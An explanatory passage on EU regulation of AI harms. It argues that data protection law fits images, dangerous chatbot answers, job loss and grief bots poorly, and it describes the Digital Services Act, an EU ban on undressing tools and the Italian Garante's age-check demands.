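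Data protection law can deal with these images, but other laws fit them better. To apply the GDPR, the DPC must identify the controller for each step and the principle it broke. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users and to society, and the European Commission is investigating X under it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photos also took effect at the start of December 2026, and an authority enforcing a ban does not have to weigh the company's interests against those of the person pictured.

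Many other harms have little or nothing to do with personal data. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison is dangerous no matter whose data the developer trained it on. If the shoe company replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot, the staff are harmed even if the chatbot handles Marta's data perfectly. The GDPR also does not protect the dead, so it would not stop a company from selling a chatbot that imitates Marta's late grandmother, unless the chatbot revealed something about living relatives.

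Data protection authorities have sometimes been the first to act on problems that are only partly about data. In early 2023, before the EU had an AI Act, Italy's Garante used its powers to demand age checks from Replika and ChatGPT. It could do so because the companies were processing children's data. It had no comparable power over what a companion chatbot may say to a lonely adult.

Other regulators are now taking on some of these problems. Kitson (2026), in *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million users a month, as a very large online search engine under the Act. The GDPR limits what OpenAI may do with a question Marta asks ChatGPT about her asthma, but she needs a different law to protect her if ChatGPT tells her to stop taking her medicine.
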